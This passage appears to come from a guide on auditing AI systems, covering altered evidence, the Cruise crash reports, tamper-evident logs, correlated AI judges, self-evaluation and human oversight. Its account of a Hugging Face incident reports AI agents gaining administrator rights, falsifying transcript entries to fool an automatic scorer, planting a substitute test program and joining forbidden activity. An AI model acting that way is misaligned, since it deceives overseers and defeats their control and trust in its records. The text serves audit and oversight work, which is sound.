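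Even when an omission is clearly marked, it can prevent readers from checking part of the reasoning. The investigators first estimated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity on the message board, then lowered this to between 3% and 4%. OpenAI had the explanation for the lower estimate removed. Readers can still place some trust in that estimate because a separate method, tracing the 100 messages, gave a consistent result.

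Sometimes the reviewer and the company cannot agree on how to describe a gap, or even whether to mention it. The investigators' first-page statement about OpenAI's redactions is meant for this case. A reviewer should agree with the company to include such a statement before the work starts, and keep sole control of its wording, so that the company cannot remove the warning along with the finding.

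## Checking whether evidence has been altered

A complete list of tests is little help if someone has changed the results on it. There are five kinds of altered evidence, and they need different checks.

| Kind | With the hiring tool | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The vendor erases the results of the fifth fairness test. | Look for the same event in a second source, such as computing bills. |
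| Editing | Someone changes the 12% of over-fifties recommended for interview to 28%. | Compare the figure with the original output. |
| Fabrication | The vendor writes up a test that nobody ran. | Ask for the raw output, then repeat the test. |
| Swapped system | The vendor submits a repaired version while the employer goes on using the old one. | Give both versions the same applications. |
| Arranged test data | The vendor rewrites the older applicants' CVs to make them look stronger. | Use applications that the reviewer collected. |

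A favourable sample, such as applications for graduate jobs only, still produces results that are true of some real applicants, but altered test data, such as rewritten CVs, does not.

All five can happen by accident. An engineer can delete the wrong folder, or send the reviewer last month's version of the tool. The reviewer loses the same evidence whether or not the change was deliberate, so the report should first list what is missing or changed and which findings depend on it. The cause is often harder to establish, but it matters because a vendor that changed one record on purpose may have changed others.

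### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and to two California regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission.

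| Regulator | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it got the full video | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging. The part of the video that showed it did not play. | 3 October | $1.5 million civil penalty |
| California DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October | Suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October |
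| California Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call in which Cruise said the car had stopped immediately | 19 October | $112,500 penalty |

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. On the day of the suspension, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) called this misleading. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the commission, stated in a sworn declaration that Cruise had sent the video in response to a data request and had never offered it.

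The false record was Cruise's written report. The regulators' documents contain no accusation that Cruise edited the recording. NHTSA's form requires a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, so a report that leaves out the dragging gives a false account even if every sentence in it is true. The case is therefore on the border between selective results and altered evidence.

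According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency received the full video shortly before Cruise's first written report. That report left out the dragging, as did a second on 11 October. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November. For a month, NHTSA had a video and a written account that did not match. Comparing them could have revealed the omission, so a reviewer who obtains an original record should check the summary against it straight away.

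It is harder to say whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. An outside review, whose findings Cruise published, concluded that its staff had played or tried to play the full video in each meeting, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of them. According to the review, the staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they wanted the video to "speak for itself". OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the law firm that did the review did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. The review's findings are compatible with the DMV's account, since a video that freezes and one that someone has cut short can look the same to the audience.

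Cruise gave NHTSA a false written report, which a frozen video does not explain. In November 2024, the company admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

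The California commission did not have to prove intent. Under its rules, a company can mislead it just by omitting an essential fact. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed in a settlement to pay the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. The three payments add up to about $2.1 million. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more, because it had to stop its commercial driverless service in the state.

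After the crash, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Reviewers who find one false record should ask for a similar review of earlier reports. They can avoid the problem with the video by taking a copy during the meeting and noting its length and start and end times.

### When the tested system is not the one in use

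In April 2025, Meta released an AI model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The score came from a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. In a statement that Willison quoted, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised.

Meta replied that it experiments with many customised versions. This defence has some force, because the company's launch announcement had described the version on the leaderboard as an experimental chat version, so anyone who read it closely could have seen the difference. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. But a developer who downloaded Maverick because of its score got a different version, which ranked far lower when it was later tested on the leaderboard.

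A reviewer can often detect a swapped model by putting the same questions many times to both the model supplied and the original. Language models vary their wording from run to run, so the reviewer has to compare the whole spread of answers rather than single ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. For 11 of them, the spread differed from that of the model Meta had published. The providers weren't necessarily cheating, since companies often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can also change its answers.

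This method needs a trustworthy copy for comparison. Anyone can download an open model, but only the developer has a closed one, so the reviewer should get the developer to keep the tested version and provide access to it. The hiring tool is easier to check. If it always gives the same application the same score, the reviewer can submit two hundred applications to both the reviewed version and the employer's live version, and even one difference in scores would show that something has changed. The reviewer should access the live version through the employer's ordinary account, to test what the employer actually uses.

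Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package can silently load fewer rules than its name and version suggest, so matching version numbers are not enough to confirm what was running. They want reviewers to record the configuration that was actually running, including the safety filters.

### Record problems in the Hugging Face incident

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced both accidental and deliberate changes to the records. The accidental change happened before the attack. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal software server since May, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's staff found that someone had gained administrator rights on the server. On 6 July, the company replaced it with a fresh installation, which erased all the messages.

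Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI but describes the loss as a side effect of the rebuild. That is probably right, because OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the leaders of incident response did not yet know how significant the messages were. But the same report says responders had noticed the message board on 27 June, nine days before the rebuild. If they had recognised it as evidence, the company could have copied the messages first.

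Some of the messages may still exist. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. If that storage includes the messages, the rebuild removed them only from the live system. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the rebuild and no messages from the ten days leading up to it. For those days, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. Any later investigation should ask for the preserved storage.

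The deliberate changes were in the agents' transcripts. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word is shown printing another. When agents explained the changes in their reasoning, they were always trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. However, the true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways.

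The agents set up a new message board on 8 July, and OpenAI copied its contents for the investigators on 20 July. OpenAI has said that agents had administrator rights on the underlying system by 19 July, so they could have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues mention the risk of changes on 19 July. The period of risk may have been longer, since OpenAI's report says that agents had obtained a key to administrator access on 13 July.

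OpenAI also found that agents had planted a substitute for a trusted test program on the server. If a test had used the substitute, the agent would have controlled the target it was supposed to attack, and its score would have been meaningless. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the substitute.

| Question | What METR and Redwood found | What they could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI redact the transcripts? | OpenAI attested that it had not, and they noticed no sign of it. | A removal that left no sign |
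| Did agents falsify entries on a large scale? | They found only small, obvious tests. | Falsification too subtle to show in a transcript |
| Did agents erase earlier entries? | Many wanted to, but there was no sign that any succeeded by 13 July. | A success that removed its own traces, or one after 13 July |
| Did agents change the message board? | Some tried, and none appeared to succeed. | Changes made with administrator rights before the copy |

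The investigators considered serious tampering unlikely. They argued that the crude tests they saw were far from tampering that hides all its traces, and that agents working towards such tampering would have left some intermediate cases. They looked for these and found none. This argument is good for the week for which they had transcripts, but much weaker for the following week, when the agents had more access and the investigators had no transcripts to search.

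The test of 100 random messages also could not detect deleted messages, because it sampled only messages that were still on the board. It could only reveal missing transcripts. To find deleted messages, a reviewer has to start from the transcripts, choose some actions that posted a message, and check that each message is still on the board.

### Who could have changed the record

Hashing and signing can replace some of this guesswork. Hashing turns a file into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing even one character produces a different one. Comparing file sizes is a much weaker check. In data that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, a service found that 298 web pages had changed between visits, but 294 of them were still the same length.

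To sign a file digitally, the signer marks its fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. A signature does not stop a company from editing its own file and signing it again. To make such a change detectable, the company can send each fingerprint to an outside witness when it creates the record. A reviewer can later recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the witness's copy.

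Ghanem and Al-Bander use these techniques in a scale that gives evidence one of four grades, depending on who could have changed a record without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still change it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: self-report | The AI system's own account of what it did | The system itself, its operator or its provider |
| 1: provider's log | A log that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
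| 2: signed log with outside witnesses | Signed records whose fingerprints outsiders also hold | A provider that writes a false record at the start |
| 3: attested execution | Records from protected hardware that also proves which software ran | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection |

With an ordinary log (grade 1), the vendor could change the hiring tool's 12% to 28% a month after the test without leaving a trace. With a witnessed log (grade 2), the edited file would no longer match the fingerprint held by the witness. But if the vendor writes 28% on the day of the test, the witness receives the fingerprint of a false figure, and every later check will pass. Attested execution (grade 3) is meant to prevent this by running the test inside a sealed part of a computer chip, which issues proof of which program produced the result.

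The top grade proves which program ran, but it does not show that the records are complete, and running a badly designed test in a sealed chip does not improve the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that one technique for this grade, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, is not ready for routine use with the largest models.

A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. A provider's log is graded on the assumption that the agent has no control over it. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would normally count as a provider's log because OpenAI kept them, but some of the agents gained partial control over their own logs. The entries they could falsify deserve no more trust than a self-report. Conclusions based on many transcripts are safer than those based on one agent's account.

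Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimums: a provider's log for low-risk systems, a witnessed log for high-risk ones and attested execution where safety is critical. They note that the logs required by the EU's AI Act do not have to reveal tampering. A small vendor could exceed the Act's requirements at almost no cost by emailing the reviewer a fingerprint of each results file on the day of the test, without having to share the results themselves until later.

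### How many records to check

Most existing records have no fingerprint, so a reviewer has to compare them with the originals by hand. Usually there is time for only a sample. If a share f of the records has been altered and the reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the records has been altered, each sampled record has a 1 − f chance of being genuine. The chance that all n records in the sample are genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

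| Share of records altered | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 89% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Checking thirty records would therefore probably reveal alteration on the scale of the Hugging Face transcripts. If only 1% of the records had been altered, a reviewer checking thirty would miss it about three times out of four. A reviewer who finds no alteration in thirty records can conclude that widespread alteration is unlikely, but not that all the records are intact.

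The formula also assumes that the reviewer will recognise any altered record in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, f has to be halved. When 7% of records are altered, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of thirty then falls from 89% to 66%. A larger sample does not help if the alterations leave no visible trace. The investigators searched all the transcripts, but their figure of 7% is still a minimum because they could count only the alterations they recognised.

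A random sample is also unlikely to reveal a change to a single important record. If someone had altered one of 1,300 transcripts, a sample of thirty would have about a 2% chance of including it. The vendor of the hiring tool would have no reason to alter hundreds of files when the whole case depends on the 12% figure. The reviewer should compare every record that a conclusion depends on with its original, and use random samples for the rest.

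### Preserving evidence during repairs

After an incident, a company has good reasons to change its systems quickly. On 20 July, while agents still had access to its servers, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began to rebuild the affected systems. Leaving everything untouched for an investigator would have been reckless. OpenAI describes a controlled process for preserving and then removing files that the agents had left on another company's platform, which is the right order.

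Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate after a serious incident. During the investigation, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The rule will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the first of the delayed high-risk duties begin.

The rule is also fairly weak, because the provider has to give notice but does not have to wait for permission. It would probably not have preserved the agents' messages on 6 July, because OpenAI was repairing a software server and did not yet know that it had a serious incident to report.

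A company can cover such cases with its own rule. Before anyone rebuilds a system that has behaved strangely, someone must copy its storage, record the copy's fingerprint and give that fingerprint to a person outside the repair team. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a full copy, the team can disconnect the system first and copy it afterwards. The vendor of the hiring tool should do the same before it installs a repaired version. Otherwise, the version that rejected an applicant may no longer exist when she complains.

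## Using AI to review AI

A small sample of records will usually miss a single altered one, but people often cannot read every record. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and colleagues report that the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). Even a one-million-token transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In six eight-hour days, three investigators together could have read about three of the 1,300.

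They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents. Company auditors are also turning to agents to test whole sets of records instead of samples, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander.

An AI reviewer that reads everything can still fail to recognise a fault. The risk is greatest in AI self-review, where the reviewer is the same model as the system under review or shares important components with it. Both learned from the same data, and they may also use the same safety filters and software for fetching records. If a false invoice misleads an AI purchasing agent, it will probably also mislead a second copy of that agent.

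### The mathematics of shared mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is p². If they tend to miss the same faults, the chance is higher:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same faults. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the variance of each reviewer's misses is p(1 − p). Multiplying this variance by r gives the covariance, which is how much higher the chance of both reviewers missing a fault is than it would be if their misses were unrelated.

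A similar formula covers larger panels. The average of n reviewers' misses has a variance of p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). For unrelated reviewers the last bracket equals 1, so n correlated reviewers carry as much information as this number of unrelated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/r. At r = 0.5, a panel of any size is worth no more than two reviewers. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of faults.

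| Correlation r | Chance that two reviewers both miss a fault | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | What nine reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 3.5 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 0.91 | 9.2% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

The third column matters most to anyone paying for a second review. At r = 0.44, the second reviewer catches only half of what the first one missed.

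The effective number describes how much the panel's average error rate varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also does not show how often every reviewer misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander model these shared misses by assuming that some faults are invisible to anyone who shares a given component. With p = 0.10 and r = 0.44, up to about 4.6% of all faults could be invisible in this way. In that worst case, seven more reviewers would add almost nothing to the first two.

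### The nine-judge result

Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the value 0.44 from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which reported that nine AI judges together amounted to roughly two independent votes. They put nine and two into the formula and solved for r. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

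The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, a test in which they pick the better of two answers. There the correlation was 0.44, and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. "Two votes" is therefore a fair summary of both results. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated their correlation of 0.44 from that rounded figure, but it matches the one Kohli measured on RewardBench.

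The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that judges with the same individual weaknesses but unrelated errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree, may explain some of these errors, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

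Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91–93% of them, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

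Using a copy of the same model as the reviewer is worse still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on estimation questions correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.59 between answers from different models. None of these tasks is an audit, so the exact correlations may differ in audits. But all four studies found correlated errors, so a reviewer who assumes r = 0 will be far too confident.

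### Whether models favour their own work

An AI reviewer might also approve work because it resembles the reviewer's own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with 39 models and 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how far its mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

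The measure of overlap counts only agreement beyond the chance level as similarity, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be because the similar models were better, since a good judge will resemble other good models. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

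"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The paper does not claim to have shown that a model's similarity to an AI judge causes the higher marks it gets from that judge. Showing this would require making a model less like the judge without making it worse, which the paper describes as an open problem.

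Later work has lowered estimates of favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and found that strong models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge had done badly on the task itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most harmful self-preference isn't favouritism either. A judge that could not answer a question may be guessing when it compares two answers to it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the vote changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Some bias remained, especially in larger Qwen models. Asking judges to reason step by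 step, which the 2025 paper had recommended, helped in some cases and made things worse in others.

An AI reviewer may prefer its own wrong answer because it favours its own work or because it can't tell which answer is right. On the 50 questions that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong in one general-knowledge test, it gave its own wrong answer a 62% chance of being better than a correct one, compared with about 43% for another model's wrong answer. Favouritism therefore accounts for about 19 points, and the rest comes from failing to recognise the correct answer. If the hiring tool's vendor replaced its AI reviewer with another model of the same ability, that would remove at most those 19 points.

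### The agents that analysed the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, so the model was partly reviewing its own actions. The analysis agents often directed large groups of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but short excerpts made little sense out of context, so they often had to accept an agent's account.

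Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The results also depended on how strictly the investigators defined what they were looking for. One search found that at least 20% of the attacking agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the share at around 50%.

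The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The agent that first wrote up the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was deceptive, although the attacker had used stolen credentials and given it a harmless-sounding description. A second agent erred further in the same direction by suggesting that even this account might be too harsh. The mathematics of shared mistakes gives reason to worry about this kind of failure.

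GPT-5.6 Sol might also have lied in its analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Copies of the model had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity during the attack, and reading about that activity might have made the analysis agents more likely to collude.

The investigators defend their use of AI on the grounds that a similar study would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without it. Given the reading times, they are clearly right. They also concede that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, and that better instructions removed only some of those errors. They warn that the agents' summaries may make the attackers look more innocent or better organised than they were. The report's accounts of individual episodes therefore warrant more caution than the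 quotations that a person checked.

The defence justifies using AI, but not relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. Sending confidential transcripts to a rival company's model would presumably have needed OpenAI's permission. An open model running on OpenAI's machines could perhaps have reread a sample, though a weaker model might have struggled with such long, technical records.

### Developers that use a model to evaluate itself

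Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that the card's section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure disclosed that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The analysis praises Anthropic as more open than any other leading developer, but objects that the company largely dismissed the problem after admitting it.

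The model did more than debugging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi relays AI commentator Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models carried out so much of the evaluation. thezvi also describes most of the system card as Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision.

Letting a model repair its own tests is riskier than letting it grade answers. If a grade is wrong, someone can reread the answer, provided the developer has kept it. A faulty repair can distort every later result, even when nobody intends it. Li and colleagues, who audited safety benchmarks, introduced a scoring error of their own while fixing an earlier one. A developer in a hurry can still have a person read every change the model makes to the test code, then rerun a test whose correct result is known.

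Anthropic has also tested its models for favouritism. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the experiment. Claude models rated transcripts, and the company measured whether they gave higher ratings when told that Claude was the author. The ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. This fits the finding by Roytburg and colleagues that favouritism is usually small. But the company varied only what it told the models about the author, so the experiment could not reveal faults that Claude models overlook in anyone's work.

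### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | With the hiring tool | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | A model from a different company reviews the applications and scores. | Mistakes that most models make |
| Fixed rules | A short program compares how often the tool recommends each age group. | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Planted errors | The reviewer hides known scoring faults among real cases and counts how many the AI reviewer reports. | Faults unlike the planted ones |
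| A named signatory | One person signs the opinion and can refuse to. | Faults that neither the AI nor the person noticed |

Adding a model from another vendor is easy, but it helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

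Mixing strong and weak models increased independence much more. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was just 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.88 independent judges to 3.83. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

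Small models may therefore be more useful for flagging cases for human review than for deciding them by vote. In Kohli's study, the panel was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% when any dissented. A human reviewer with limited time should look at the disagreements first, expect many false alarms, and also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, since 9% of those were wrong.

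**Fixed rules** share no training with the model. In the false invoice case, a rule could have blocked any payment to a changed bank account unless the file recorded a telephone call to the supplier. That rule would have stopped the payment however convincing the invoice looked. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend such rules for the checks that matter most. They compare AI panels with safety electronics. An engineering standard for those electronics expects about 0.5% to 5% of failures in deliberately varied equipment to have a common cause, while they calculate that the share could be as high as 46% for the nine-judge panel.

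Rules can share faults too. A program that reads its records through the same broken connection as the AI agent will get the same incomplete data. Different people who write rules also make similar mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

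A reviewer can measure p and r instead of guessing them by using **planted errors**. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 of 200 planted errors, including 10 that both miss. Then p is 0.10, the chance that both miss an error is 0.05, and r is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44. The file should also contain sound records, because an AI reviewer that flags everything will catch every planted error.

Hossain and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how judges' errors overlap. The method tolerates some errors in the answer key. When they deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the answers, the estimated correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200 examples. Clever ways of combining votes do not replace the need for better reviewers, since the stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between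 the real panel and an independent one.

For the hiring tool, the reviewer should start with rules for faults that can be defined exactly, such as a gap between age groups. The reviewer can then plant errors to test how well an AI reviewer catches other faults, such as unfair comments in the tool's summaries of applicants. A second vendor's model is worth paying for if it catches planted errors that the first model missed.

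Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI systems to gather evidence and suggest explanations, but want the opinion issued by a **named signatory** who has the authority to withhold it. They note that British and American audit regulators expect the same when auditors use generative AI. Signing alone does not find faults, so the signatory should recheck the decisive findings against the original records. People who see only an AI's conclusion may simply defer to it. For the hiring tool, that means recounting the recommendations for applicants over and under fifty from the original output. If there are too many records to recheck every important finding, the signatory should say which findings rely only on the AI.

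## Testing whether a human reviewer can change the outcome

A recruiter who oversees the hiring tool may face hundreds of its decisions in a day, while someone who signs a single audit opinion can take days over it. The employer can either require the recruiter to approve each rejection before it goes out, or let the tool send rejections by itself and have the recruiter step in when something looks wrong.

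If an approver does nothing, the applicant waits, but if a person who can step in does nothing, the rejection goes out. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, call the approver a gate and argue that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. They would reserve the word "oversight" for the person who can step in. That seems too strict, because an approver who reads the applications and sometimes refuses is also checking the tool. But approvals are easy to mistake for evidence of review, since an approver signs every case, including those nobody read.

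### What either role needs

| Condition | What the recruiter needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The application and the reasons for the score | The screen shows a score and an "approve" button. |
| Time | Enough time to read the application before the decision takes effect | Recruiters can meet their quota only by not reading. |
| Competence | Knowledge of the job and of the tool's usual mistakes | The recruiter cannot name a mistake the tool makes. |
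| Authority | The power to reverse a decision | An override needs a manager's consent, which managers rarely give. |
| No penalty for disagreeing | A manager who treats a justified override as good work | Overrides count against the recruiter's targets. |

Time is the easiest of these to check. A recruiter who handles 100 cases an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is enough to read about 150 words, and most CVs are longer than that.

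### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no amendments in it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
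- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum.

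Like the Act's other delayed high-risk duties, Article 14 will not apply to the hiring tool until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change, citing late technical standards and late preparations in the member states.

Article 14 covers information and authority fairly well, but it doesn't mention time or protection for people who disagree. Its answer to automation bias is also weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. With the hiring tool, the employer sets the recruiter's quota, and the vendor may never learn what it is.

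### Ben Green's argument

The best-known case against relying on human overseers comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, who surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. His argument has six steps:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can tell the algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones.
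3. People usually cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves most of the algorithm's harms in place.
5. It nevertheless reassures officials and the public, and so makes the algorithm seem acceptable.
6. When something goes wrong, the overseer gets the blame instead of the people who built and chose the system.

Green concludes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

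Green's argument depends mostly on its third step. He cites research in which police in London checking matches from live face recognition judged them correct at three times the true rate. In other studies, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. However, Green also notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. This only slightly weakens his conclusion, because he asks agencies for evidence about their own overseers and does not claim that oversight always fails.

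Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if judges may not let it change any.

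The sixth step does not depend on the third, because Green argues that even reliable human oversight would let agency leaders and vendors escape responsibility for their choices. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigators and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible.

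Madeleine Elish described this pattern in 2019 and called it a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over an accident can take the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The accounts clerk in the false-invoice case was nearly blamed this way. Operators can still be at fault, but before blaming one, an investigator should check whether the operator had the information, time, competence and authority to prevent the harm.

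### Replies from research on effective oversight

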